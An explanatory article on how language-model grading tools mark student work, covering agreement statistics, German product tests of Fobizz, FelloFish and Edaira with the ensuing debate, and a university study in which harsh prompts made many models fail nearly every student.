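# AI grading in schools: which faults engineering can fix and which follow from how language models work

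## How a language model turns a student's text into a grade

Automated grading is the use of software to mark students' written work and, in newer products, to comment on it. An early system, Project Essay Grade (1966), used surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a human marker would give. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing companies later built richer versions of this method, fitting a formula to essays that people had already marked and then applying it to new ones. These systems did well on essays like those in the original collection and often struggled with other kinds.

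ChatGPT, which became public in late 2022, runs on a large language model (from here on, a model), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People can instruct a model in ordinary language, so a paragraph of instructions is enough to get a grade, and nobody has to collect a thousand marked essays first. A grading tool is the product a school uses. It combines a model with the vendor's instructions, a rubric (the list of criteria and points used to mark work), software and screens.

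Singapore's Education Ministry has built an AI marking tool called Markly. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it on written work, and some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes an English teacher, Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the system could imitate his feedback. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades the finished work himself. The ministry's Short Answer Feedback Assistant suggests both marks and comments, in any subject. Tests of similar German products led to the claim that some of their faults are structural, meaning that better software would not remove them.

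### From essay to number

For example, a student writes a 300-word essay on why a river town floods, to be graded from 1 to 5. The teacher has entered the question, a mark scheme and a note that an essay earns at most 3 if it doesn't mention land use. When the student submits the essay, the software combines it with the teacher's entries into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of the prompt used to have three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. The prompt first tells the model to act as an experienced examiner at the university in question and to "Mark the submission below on the institution's 0-100 scale." Depending on the version, it then provides the grade boundaries or the full rubric, the share of past work in each grade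 band, and an instruction to judge criterion by criterion or to choose a band before a mark. It ends by specifying the format of the answer.

If a tool uses a reference answer, that answer goes into the same text. *(C1,iii) Add Short Answer Feedback Assistant (Enhanced)*, a guide for teachers from Singapore's Ministry of Education, explains that each question takes either a suggested answer or a rubric, but not both, plus any marking instructions the teacher adds. The wording of these entries affects the marks. The ministry's *Tips on Writing Suggested Answers for Short Answer Feedback Assistant (ShortAnsFA)* warns that marking may go wrong when several points in the suggested answer have similar meanings. The model receives all of this as one continuous text, in which only markers and phrasing separate the teacher's instructions from the student's words.

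The model then calculates how likely each word or part of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. This continues until the grade and comments are complete.

Suppose that, at the point where the mark belongs, the probabilities are 55 percent for "3", 30 for "4", 10 for "2" and 5 for "5". The software then chooses a mark using a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero it picks the most likely mark, so the essay gets a 3. At 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so grading the same text a hundred times would produce about thirty 4s. Values in between favor the most likely mark more than 1 does. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add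 up to 100 percent. At 0.5, the chance of a 3 rises to about 75 percent and that of a 4 falls to about 22. If the student deserved a 4, a lower temperature makes the software give the wrong mark more consistently. Even at zero, repeated gradings of the same text sometimes differ, for technical reasons.

Each piece of text the model writes depends on the pieces already on the page. If the tool asks for the mark first and the model gives a 3, the comments will tend to justify a 3. If the comments come first, the mark follows from them.

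In the last step, ordinary software copies the mark from the model's answer to the teacher's screen. Corsi and colleagues required each answer in a fixed form, with one field for the mark, one for the model's stated confidence (which proved uninformative), and one for the probabilities of all the permitted marks. The fixed form ensures that there is a mark to copy, but not that the mark is right. Corsi and colleagues also sent each assignment to the model in a separate request, so the model graded it without any memory of the others, unlike a teacher, who remembers the essays already marked.

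### Where the probabilities come from

A language model is first trained to predict how passages of human-written text continue. The training program compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real one more probable next time. This stage isn't designed to teach grading, but models can still grade, presumably because the text includes essays, rubrics and teachers' comments, and predicting it well requires learning the patterns that connect them.

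After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so AI companies train it further on human preferences. People rate or compare its answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In *Large Language Model-Powered Automated Assessment*, a review of 49 studies, Emirtekin (2025) considers this method particularly valuable for education, where marking criteria can be ambiguous. In general-purpose models, however, the ratings mostly reward answers that people find helpful and well put, rather than accurate marks.

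Developers can fine-tune a language model for marking by continuing its training on student answers paired with the marks teachers gave them. The resulting system is closely related to older essay-scoring systems. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (Jukiewicz and Wyrwa, 2025) lists a primary-school mathematics study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 matched teachers better than GPT-4, a newer model, did without such training. But Corsi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs more marked scripts from each institution than real collections usually hold.

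Three to five scripts, as in Ghazali's case, are too few for that. Sets this small normally go into the prompt as worked examples and leave the model itself unchanged. Examples often help, but the results are sensitive to which ones are used and in what order. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which reordering a fixed set of examples moved a model between near-best and near-chance accuracy.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. They generate it one piece at a time, as they do the answer, so the mark follows generated text about the essay instead of following the essay directly. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that developers cannot switch this reasoning off in those models.

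Users are losing the ability to set a model's temperature. In March 2026 Corsi and colleagues could still set it to zero for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The next Opus model ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a software package with a similar purpose, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value but the default. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1. A school that asks its vendor to set the temperature to zero may be asking for something the underlying model no longer offers.

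### Consistency, agreement and validity

People can mean three different things when they call a grader reliable. Consistency is how closely its grades match when it marks the same work again. Agreement is how closely its grades match those of human markers. Validity is whether the grade measures what it should, which in the flood essay is understanding of floods rather than something like sentence length.

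AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested consistency and agreement on separate sets of papers from a handwritten computer graphics exam, because a grader can pass one test and fail the other. A grader that passes both may still not be valid, since two markers can give the same mark based on different evidence. Corsi and colleagues found that, of 33 surface features of the assignments, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, human marks correlated reliably with five and the averaged marks of the three models with twenty.

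Mean absolute error, the simplest measure of agreement, is the average difference between the tool's mark and the human's, regardless of which is higher. In AlGhamdi's study it was 0.85 marks out of 20, with AlGhamdi as the only human marker. For the three models that Corsi and colleagues tested, it ranged from 5.0 to 8.6 marks out of 100, depending on the model and the university. A UK degree class is usually ten marks wide. Because the measure ignores the direction of each difference, it cannot show severity, a grader's steady tendency to mark lower or higher than others do. Averaging the differences with their plus or minus signs does show it. In Corsi and colleagues' data, every model marked lower than the humans at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks on average.

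Researchers often report consistency as an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between essays rather than between repeated markings of the same essay. A value near 1 means that the repeated marks hardly differ. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times and got 0.968 to 0.999. When the statistic compares a tool with a human, it matters which version a vendor quotes, because one version ignores a steady difference in severity and another counts it as disagreement. AlGhamdi cites a 2024 test of ChatGPT on 31 English exam essays in which the same marks scored 0.77 on the first version and 0.61 on the second.

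The commonest measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*, a 2026 review of 107 studies, found in 41.8 percent of them. For every essay, square the distance between the tool's mark and the human's, so that a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one, and take the average. Then work out what that average would be if someone shuffled the tool's marks at random among the essays. Then:

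kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed ÷ average squared distance after shuffling)

Perfect agreement gives 1. A tool that does no better than its own marks shuffled gets 0, and it is possible to do worse.

The shuffling matters because marks bunch in the middle. Suppose teachers gave 10 percent of essays a 1, 20 percent a 2, 40 percent a 3, 20 percent a 4 and 10 percent a 5. A grader that ignores the essays and always gives 3 matches the teachers' mark 40 percent of the time and is within one point 80 percent of the time. Its average squared distance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2. Shuffling identical 3s changes nothing, so the second average is also 1.2, and kappa is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 1.2 = 0.

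In one example, a grader ranks essays well but gives each one a point too many, except those that already deserve the top grade of 5. Its grades' average squared distance from the correct ones is 0.9, compared with 2.9 after shuffling.

| Grader | Exactly right | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 3 | 40% | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| One point too generous | 10% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.69 |

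The useless grader beats the generous one on exact marks and mean absolute error, and it is perfectly consistent. Taking one point off every mark would make the generous grader right for 90 percent of the essays. So a vendor's "80 percent within one point" means little unless you know the spread of the teachers' marks, and a grader can have a good kappa even when nearly all its marks are too high.

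### How closely tools match human markers

AlGhamdi repeats a range from Emirtekin's review as a kappa of 0.45 to 0.99. The 0.99 is a kappa from a study of short answers in medical exams, but the 0.45 is an intraclass correlation from a comparison of GPT-4 with one experienced marker on essays. Because the two figures come from different measures and different kinds of task, they are not the worst and best results on a single scale.

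Li and colleagues analysed kappa separately and found an even wider spread, from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 38 studies for which they recorded it. Measurement specialists prefer a kappa of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores, and many of the studies fall short of that. Even within one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompting and the set of essays.

Results tended to be better on large public essay collections than on the ordinary classroom writing that schools grade. On university essays, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found kappas between −0.04 and 0.02, no better than the grader that always gives 3. In tests by Corsi and colleagues, the best kappa for any model or combination of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, although each model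 used the same prompt design at all three.

The evidence conflicts on whether rubrics improve AI grading. Li and colleagues found higher agreement where the prompt contained a detailed rubric and sample essays, but the studies they compared differed in many other ways. Corsi and colleagues varied the rubric across 27 versions of the prompt. The full rubric improved no model, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. This result is better controlled, but it rests on 146 assignments in one subject.

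Human markers disagree as well. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on UK psychology degrees, in which correlations between first and second markers on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. A tool's agreement with one teacher has to be compared with the agreement between two teachers, which a school can only measure by having two of its own teachers mark the same scripts independently.

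## The German product tests and the claim that the faults are structural

Fobizz, a German company, sells AI tools to schools and says more than 500,000 teachers at over 7,500 schools use its service. Three German states hold licenses, and Rhineland-Palatinate pays 1.75 million euros a year for its own, according to heise online's *38C3*, a report on a talk at a hackers' congress in December 2024. Rainer Mühlhoff, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Osnabrück, and Marte Henningsen gave the talk shortly after publishing a test of Fobizz's KI-Korrekturhilfe (AI grading assistant), which graded student work and commented on it. Mühlhoff and Henningsen (2024), in *Chatbots im Schulunterricht*, reported that its grades were often random. They blamed the inherent limits of large language models and expected no fundamental improvement in this or similar tools any time soon.

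### The Fobizz test

The test used a single task, which was to write a reasoned opinion on lowering the voting age to 14, giving at least one argument for each side before taking a position. Mühlhoff and Henningsen put together ten answers, chosen to include difficult cases. By their judgment, one is very good and several are poor. Another is of normal length but contains false statements. One is three sentences long and comes close to refusing the work, and one describes a trip to an outdoor pool and has nothing to do with the voting age. ChatGPT wrote one of the ten.

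One text scored anywhere from 1 to 14 points when it was graded several times, on the German upper-secondary scale of 0 to 15. "It's basically like rolling the dice," Mühlhoff told the congress. The pool story's marks differed by several school grades from one grading to the next. Adding the tool's own suggestions to a text did not reliably raise its grade, and only the text written by ChatGPT reached the top marks.

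Mühlhoff (2026) points out in *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht*, a reply to critics dated September 1, that the tool also missed a simple false claim in all five runs. Chance doesn't easily explain an error that recurs in every run, so this fault differs from the random scores, and a more consistent tool could still make it.

Soon after the study appeared, Fobizz changed the tool's prompt but would not show the researchers the original. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the prompt. The later tests have the same problem, because the other vendors don't publish their prompts either and often change prompts or models without saying so.

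### FelloFish and Edaira

In *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) examined whether the Fobizz faults were specific to one vendor. They used the same task and the same ten texts, and submitted each text ten times to each of two other German products.

FelloFish is a writing companion for students, who enter a draft, get feedback, revise and hand in a final version. Teachers see a percentage for each criterion, in steps of ten. FelloFish gives no overall grade, so the researchers averaged the scores for their five criteria, which they had adapted slightly from one of the product's templates. Edaira is for teachers, who upload the texts and receive a suggested grade. It generated seven criteria for the task, worth 50 points in total, with up to 12 more points for language. The researchers left these criteria and points unchanged.

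In the table, the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores for one text, in percentage points.

| | FelloFish | Edaira |
|---|---|---|
| Widest spread for any text | 24 | 35 |
| Average spread, human-written texts | 12 | 19 |
| Off-topic text (the pool story) | 0% in every run | 6% to 19% |
| ChatGPT's text: average score | 79% | 90% |
| ChatGPT's text: spread | 4 | 17 |
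| Best human-written text: average score | 78% | 85% |

The spread overstates what a teacher would typically see, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that gap covers about three standard deviations. Two runs on the same text would then typically differ by about 4 points when the average spread is 12, and by about 7 when it is 19. For the text whose scores varied most in Edaira, the typical difference would be about 13. A student whose text is graded once can still receive one of the extreme scores, and has no way of noticing. Sean Quägwer said in an interview for *Lerne schreiben wie ein Chatbot* (Menhard, 2026) that many submissions moved by more than one school grade when the researchers had changed nothing.

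Scores on single criteria varied more than the totals. One FelloFish criterion was whether the writer takes a clear position after the introduction, which a teacher could almost answer with yes or no. Scores on it for the same text differed by up to 40 points. Edaira's language score for a text that the researchers considered very good, with few spelling mistakes, ranged from 0 to 10 out of 12.

Edaira's marks for the pool story are less bad than they look, because it gave the text zero on every content criterion in all ten runs. The 6 to 19 percent came entirely from language points, about 4 to 12 of the 62 points available. A rubric that reserves a fifth of the marks for language will give some of them to a well-written text on the wrong subject, and a school may or may not want that. The real fault is that the language score for the same short text varied so much between runs.

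These numbers don't fully support some of the authors' conclusions. Mühlhoff and Quägwer write that the scatter affects ordinary work of middling quality most, but FelloFish's widest spread was on a text they rated good to very good. They also write that a top grade is almost out of reach without AI. In FelloFish, ChatGPT's text beat the best human text by only one point, and that human text's scores had varied by 24 points. In Edaira the gap was five points, but the scores for ChatGPT's text were hardly more stable than those for the other texts.

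### Revising on the tool's advice

If a tool's feedback is good, following it should raise the grade. Mühlhoff and Quägwer tested this with three texts: a good one, a middling one and the one with three sentences. They revised each text using the tool's suggestions, submitted the result as a new text, and repeated this through five versions.

FelloFish's scores rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. A text scored clearly higher as a final submission than as a draft, and when the researchers entered the same text, unchanged, as a new student's first draft, the score dropped again. FelloFish takes the earlier draft into account when it grades the final version, which probably explains the pattern. A vendor could presumably remove it by grading each version on its own, but might prefer to keep it to reward progress.

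In Edaira, the good and the middling text started with very high scores, which fell in the long run as the researchers followed the tool's advice. The three-sentence text's score rose a lot at first, then went up and down without reaching full marks. The researchers had each version graded only once, and Edaira's scores for the same text vary by 19 points on average, so some of this movement is random variation. A student who follows the advice and loses marks is badly served whether the cause is the advice or the random variation.

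The three-sentence text also did well in FelloFish. The feedback included example sentences, and adding them to the text raised the score sharply in the first round. After that round, the text had more sentences from the tool than from the supposed student.

The researchers therefore tested copying directly, using all the texts except the pool story. They revised each one in three ways: by pasting in FelloFish's example sentences word for word, by making the same points in different words, and by ignoring the feedback and improving the text as they saw fit. The copied versions scored on average 7.6 points higher than the paraphrased ones and 13.6 points higher than the independent revisions. The largest gaps were 18 and 38 points, respectively. No paraphrase scored higher than its copied counterpart, though at least one tied.

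Each version was again graded only once, but chance is a poor explanation for the result. One of the nine texts was a tie, and if copying made no difference, the copied version would do better in all eight of the others only about once in 256 tries. A stronger objection is that the copied versions may simply have been better. No independent reviewer checked that the paraphrases were equally good. The researchers also restarted FelloFish when it offered no example sentences, so the copied versions came from sessions with usable feedback.

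In a separate test they submitted a text that contained no argument and only described how to build a good one. Edaira gave it 92.7 percent, higher than the average score it gave ChatGPT's essay. The trick did not work on FelloFish.

### The objections and Mühlhoff's answers

Hendrik Haverkamp, the founder of FelloFish, and Benedikt Wisniewski criticized the studies in an episode of the podcast *Kompass KI* on August 28, 2026. Others criticized them on LinkedIn and Bluesky. Four days after the episode, Mühlhoff answered fourteen objections in a rebuttal. He rejected most, accepted two about the AI text and the copying test, and partly accepted another.

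Critics objected that FelloFish gives feedback, not grades, and that the researchers had chosen a template for arguments based on source material without supplying any. Mühlhoff replied that FelloFish shows teachers a percentage for every criterion, and that researchers may test whether these percentages stay the same on repeated runs. He added that the researchers had rewritten the criteria so that none refers to source material. The paper's wording supports him on this point, since the criteria ask only for an introduction, a clear position, a developed argument, an answered counterargument and a conclusion.

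The critics' main complaint was that ten invented texts on one task cannot support conclusions about student work in general. Mühlhoff answered that the tests were meant to prove that certain faults exist, and that one documented case is enough for that. If a tool gives the same text very different scores, the fault is real even if the text is unusual. He accepted that the tests cannot show how often such faults occur in real classes, and he withdrew any statistical claim implied by phrases such as "typical" texts.

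This defense is sound for showing that a fault exists, but a few tests cannot prove that a tool has no fault. If a tool handles a difficult text correctly in ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate on that text could still be as high as one in four, at 95 percent confidence. A buyer who repeats these tests therefore learns less from finding no fault than from finding one.

Critics also wanted a proper reliability statistic. Mühlhoff computed the intraclass correlation, described in the previous section, for the Fobizz scores and got 0.718, so about 28 percent of the variation in scores came from regrading the same text. With only ten texts the estimate is rough, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.479 to 0.904. He gives the number little weight because it depends on which texts are in the collection. These texts range from a near refusal to very good, so they differ more than the essays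 of most classes, which makes the tool look more reliable. If the essays differed half as much and the scatter stayed the same, the figure would fall to about 0.39.

A harder objection to answer is that the study didn't compare the tools with teachers. Teachers are inconsistent too, so the critics ask whether the tools are any worse. Mühlhoff replied that the studies tested only whether the tools repeat their own results, and that human errors don't make a machine's errors acceptable. He is right that the tools have these faults whatever teachers do. But he and Quägwer call repeatability a basic requirement for responsible use, and they never checked whether teachers meet it. Whether a school should use a tool whose results are known to vary depends partly on how well the alternative works, and the studies provide no evidence on that.

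He also argued that machine errors do more harm because a few companies supply the models, so one bias can affect very many students, and because people tend to trust computer output too much. The first reason applies to a consistent bias, such as a preference for certain wording, but not to random errors, which raise some grades and lower others no matter how many students are graded.

His concessions concern the more striking findings. He accepted in principle the objection to the copying test, since the versions were not reviewed blind and each was graded only once. He now treats the result as a serious indication, not proof. He also agreed that one ChatGPT text cannot show that the tools prefer AI writing in general. Other research on models favoring their own style makes such a preference plausible, but he doesn't claim that it proves the same mechanism in these products. He withdrew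 part of the claim that inconsistent feedback has no "didactic value", because no students took part and the studies used no theory of good feedback. He wrote that it would be more precise to say that the contradictions endanger the tools' usefulness and call the quality of the feedback into question.

He thinks positive studies of other systems don't refute the tests. A 2023 meta-analysis that critics cite mostly covers older essay-scoring programs from 1999 to 2014, and its results vary widely. In another study, GPT-4o fine-tuned on student writing came close to human agreement, but none of the three vendors is known to use that system. The same applies to a study in slides from Europa-Universität Flensburg (2025), which used standardized English writing tasks and about 2,500 secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Models built for each writing task came close to carefully trained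 human markers and did better than ready-made general models.

Mühlhoff concludes that schools should not use a product to assess students until there is convincing, independent and public evidence about it. Nobody commissioned his tests, and they had no outside funding. The government of Bremen, where some schools use Fobizz, had already explained why it would not produce such evidence itself. In Senat Bremen's *KI-Korrekturhilfe von Fobizz bei Evaluation durchgefallen* (2025), an answer to questions from Green members of parliament, it states that teachers may not delegate grading to AI systems at all. It checks the tools it provides centrally, but considers it impossible to evaluate everything on the market. The teacher or the school is responsible for any other tool.

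### Whether three products can show a structural limit

Mühlhoff and Quägwer give two reasons for calling the faults structural. First, similar faults turned up in three products. Second, language models produce their output with an element of chance and grade by recognizing patterns in text, without an internal model of what good student work is. The two conclude that many of the problems are limits of the underlying technology rather than software errors. Quägwer told Menhard that careful prompting can reduce the variation somewhat but cannot eliminate it.

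Fobizz, once the target of this argument, now largely agrees with it. On August 2, 2026, the company announced that it would no longer offer its grading tool by default. In the statement, which Mühlhoff quotes, Fobizz said that a year and a half of intensive development had not fundamentally changed the unreliable results, and that this was not a prompt problem that the next version would solve but "a structural limitation of the technology in its current form."

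This is significant evidence, because Fobizz had a strong commercial reason to find a fix and had access to the prompt, the settings and the users' results. But the announcement as quoted contains no measurements and doesn't list the remedies Fobizz tried. Its explanation covers only one fault, different grades for the same input, so it doesn't settle whether missed falsehoods or high marks for empty text are also structural. The words "in its current form" also leave open the possibility that later models may do better.

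Critics object that nobody can draw conclusions about all present and future systems from three closed products. Mühlhoff concedes the logical point. He describes the structural explanation as an informed interpretation of recurring findings and known properties of language models, not a mathematical proof of impossibility ("kein mathematischer Unmöglichkeitsbeweis"). He thinks it is unreasonable to ask for such a proof when judging a technology that schools already use.

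Three products are also less independent than they seem. Many such services pass student texts to the same few companies' models, as Mühlhoff and Quägwer note, and vendors may make the same choices about how to use them. Shared faults could come from a shared model, from a common design, such as asking the model for a grade only once, or from something that all language models have in common. The scatter in grades varies a lot between systems. The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested had intraclass correlations of at least 0.968, against 0.718 for Fobizz. The texts and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but language models can clearly grade more consistently than the 2024 tool did.

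All three products gave different scores to identical texts, which fits the structural explanation. The results for the pool story fit it less well. In 2024 the Fobizz tool sometimes gave the story respectable marks, while FelloFish and Edaira both gave it no points for content in twenty runs between them. The text that merely described a good argument passed with Edaira but not with FelloFish. If one product makes a mistake that another product built on a language model avoids, the mistake cannot simply follow from using a language model. However, a single text and a few runs are weak evidence that the other product avoids it reliably.

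## How to tell a fixable fault from a principled limit

A structural fault can be one that nobody has removed so far or one that nobody can remove. If a vendor can remove it, a school can ask for the change and test again. If nobody can, the school has to keep the tool away from the grades that the fault affects, or give that part of the work to a teacher or to other software. There are four possible verdicts on a fault:

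| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable fault | A change of settings, prompt, software or training removes it | The software copies the mark from the wrong line of the model's answer |
| Reducible error | Engineering makes it rarer, but no known change removes it | The tool misreads untidy handwriting |
| Principled limit | It follows from how language models work or are trained, so any tool relying on a model alone has it to some degree | The model doesn't know what the teacher said in class |
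| Limit of grading itself | Every grader faces it, human markers included | Two examiners disagree about an original but badly organized essay |

A reducible error may become a fixable fault if somebody finds the change that would fix it. A principled limit remains when the model is replaced, but it applies only to a model working alone. In the table's example, the vendor can let teachers upload their lesson notes. The model still can't use information that nobody gives it, but the tool now has the notes.

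Six steps lead to a verdict:

1. Reproduce the fault with everything held constant.
2. Change one thing at a time: temperature, prompt, rubric, reference answer, model, added software, fine-tuning.
3. See whether the fault vanishes, shrinks or merely moves.
4. Ask whether human markers show it too.
5. Ask whether an argument from how models work predicts that it must remain, and what that argument assumes.
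6. Ask who holds the fix: the school, the vendor or the model's developer.

### The strict teaching assistant

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a university exam, has enough data to illustrate all six steps. In the exam, a practical test in computer vision, 570 students wrote programs that process images. Two human graders independently marked each student's work out of 35 points, and the researchers used the average of the two marks as the reference. They had language models mark the same work in 171 configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings.

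The two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, was 1.64 points from the average of their marks. This comparison favors the model, because averaging two graders cancels some of their errors, but the model was also closer to each grader separately (2.23 and 1.92 points) than they were to each other. The result shows that the model agreed well with people, but it can't show that the model's marks were more correct, because the graders' own marks were the only standard.

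The neutral prompt called the model a "strict but fair teaching assistant." A teacher who finds a tool too generous may want something firmer, so the researchers also tried a harsher prompt. It called the model a "HARSH teaching assistant" and told it to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for work that was unfinished, had bugs or departed from the rubric. It also included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

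With this prompt, the marks from 14 of the 17 open-weights models (models that anyone can download and run) differed from the human marks by at least 8 points on average. The researchers had set 8 points, about three times the gap between the human graders, as the limit of the usable range. Three models gave all or nearly all students zero for the whole exam. In one case, a model gave a student 0 on the first question, where both human graders had given 12 out of 12, although the model's own comments listed partial credits adding up to 10.

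### Reproducing the fault

A fault that appears once may be due to chance. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined two models that sometimes stated a conclusion without using the tool that could have checked it. Of the 31 prompts that produced this failure, 29 did so under only one of two random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a run). Testing each prompt once would have missed many of these failures and made the others look as if the prompt always caused them.

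The rarer a fault is, the more runs a tester needs to find it. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten has a 65 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs 29 runs.

Unannounced updates make it hard to keep a commercial product constant during testing. Mühlhoff suggests that vendors give researchers stable test access, or a way to save a session and restore it exactly. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable marks. Habibullah and colleagues had Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, mark the exam five times at temperature zero, and it repeated every mark. On a second exam, from an introductory AI course, it repeated its marks for only 59 percent of the answers. Testers therefore have to measure the ordinary variation between runs before attributing a difference to anything else.

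In the strict case, the two prompts differed only in the opening instruction, and the average error of one model, Mistral-Small-24B, rose from 3.66 to 26.03 points. Variation between runs can't plausibly explain a change that large across 570 students.

The pattern over repeated runs also gives a first hint about the cause. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, attributes mixed results from the same model to chance pushing a capable system off course. It proposes using repeated runs to separate failures that need a better model from those that need tighter control over how the model works. In grading, mixed results are weaker evidence of ability, because a tool that picks one of five grades at random is right a fifth of the time. Failing every time doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, either. Mistral-Small gave everyone zero under the strict prompt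 but graded tolerably under the neutral one.

### Changing one thing at a time

Edaira gave a high mark to the text without an argument and FelloFish did not, but the two products differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which part of the tool made the difference. The two models in *Why Didn't It Check?* also differed in many respects, from the prompt's format to how they wrote out their reasoning, so that comparison could not identify a cause either.

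Habibullah and colleagues tested the parts of the strict instruction. They kept the word "harsh" and added the two orders, first separately and then together. The table gives the average error out of 35. A model that gives everyone zero has an average error of about 26.

| Model | Neutral prompt | "Harsh" only | With the minimum-score order | With the no-partial-credit order | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
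| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The harsh tone worsens the grading by less than two points, while either order alone makes it much worse. When the researchers kept both orders but replaced "harsh" with "fair," Mistral-Small still missed by 25 points. For the Qwen model, the two orders together were worse than either alone. Testers won't find such combinations if they only change one thing at a time from the starting point.

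A model's size didn't predict how much the strict prompt worsened its grading. A model with 106 billion parameters collapsed, while one with 7 billion stayed just inside the usable range. Closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, also marked more harshly under the strict prompt, but all stayed within the usable range. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

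### Vanished, smaller or somewhere else

A fault can seem to vanish by luck when there are few test runs. Suppose a tool fails in three runs out of ten before a change and in none out of ten after it. If the change did nothing, all three failures would fall in the first ten runs about one time in ten. With six failures in twenty runs before and none in twenty after, the chance is about one in a hundred.

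Deleting the two orders removed the collapse. The researchers also tried to fix the grading while keeping the orders, using four of the affected models and the first 100 students. First they sent each line of the rubric to the model as a separate request, hoping that a small, concrete criterion would leave less room for giving zero. Three of the four models hardly improved. Then they had the model grade once with the strict prompt and once with the neutral one, and settle the differences in a third request. The model mostly chose the neutral grade in that third request, so errors fell back to roughly the neutral level, but the method took three requests instead of one.

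A failed fix shows little about whether a fault can be fixed, because another fix may work. If the researchers had stopped after splitting up the rubric, the fault would have looked resistant to careful prompting. Likewise, the year and a half Fobizz spent on its grading tool shows only that the remedies it tried were not enough.

*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tracked errors through successive automatic revisions of a prompt. The most persistent were substantive errors, such as wrong arithmetic or the wrong formula, and the study suggests that prompting alone may not overcome some of them. This is useful to know before paying for more prompt work, though a calculator can take over the arithmetic.

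Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three ways a model can fail a test of an ability it has. The test may demand something extra, such as an explicit judgment about grammar when the aim is to measure the model's sensitivity to grammar. The model may have too little room to compute, for example when it must answer at once. Or another process inside the model may interfere. All three can affect a grading tool. A tester can check for the first by changing the form of the question, and for the second by letting the model reason before it gives a mark.

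A successful fix is much stronger evidence, since it shows that the fault did not follow from how language models work. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams by training a small add-on to each model and leaving the original unchanged. On work by students left out of the training, fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average error under the strict prompt from 23.81 points to 1.85. After fine-tuning, the strict prompt and two other harsh versions raised the error by at most 0.32 points across all five models and both exams.

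Only three of those five are among the 14 models that collapsed on the full exam, so the repair is untested on the other eleven, though it is likely to work on them. It may also have a drawback, because a model that hardly reacts to a harsh instruction will probably not mark more strictly when a teacher has good reason to ask for it.

On the second exam, the same strict prompt made ten of the 17 open-weights models worse and seven better. Qwen3-Coder-30B's average error rose from 4.50 to 14.91 on the computer-vision exam but fell from 11.12 to 5.58 on the second, out of about 65 points. With the neutral prompt, it had marked the second exam 10.44 points too high on average, and the strict prompt happened to cancel most of that. A school that tested only on the second exam would think the strict prompt was an improvement, and grading on the next exam could go badly wrong. Testers should therefore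 check severity, meaning how far marks are too high or too low on average, as well as the average error.

### Whether human markers show it too

In the study, the average gap between paired human graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, and one student's two marks differed by 24.1 points out of 35. Some graders were also consistently harsher than their partners. But the average marks of the 20 graders all lay within 6.55 points of one another, so no grader came close to failing a whole class. The human graders didn't receive the strict instruction, so the study can't show how much it would have changed their marks.

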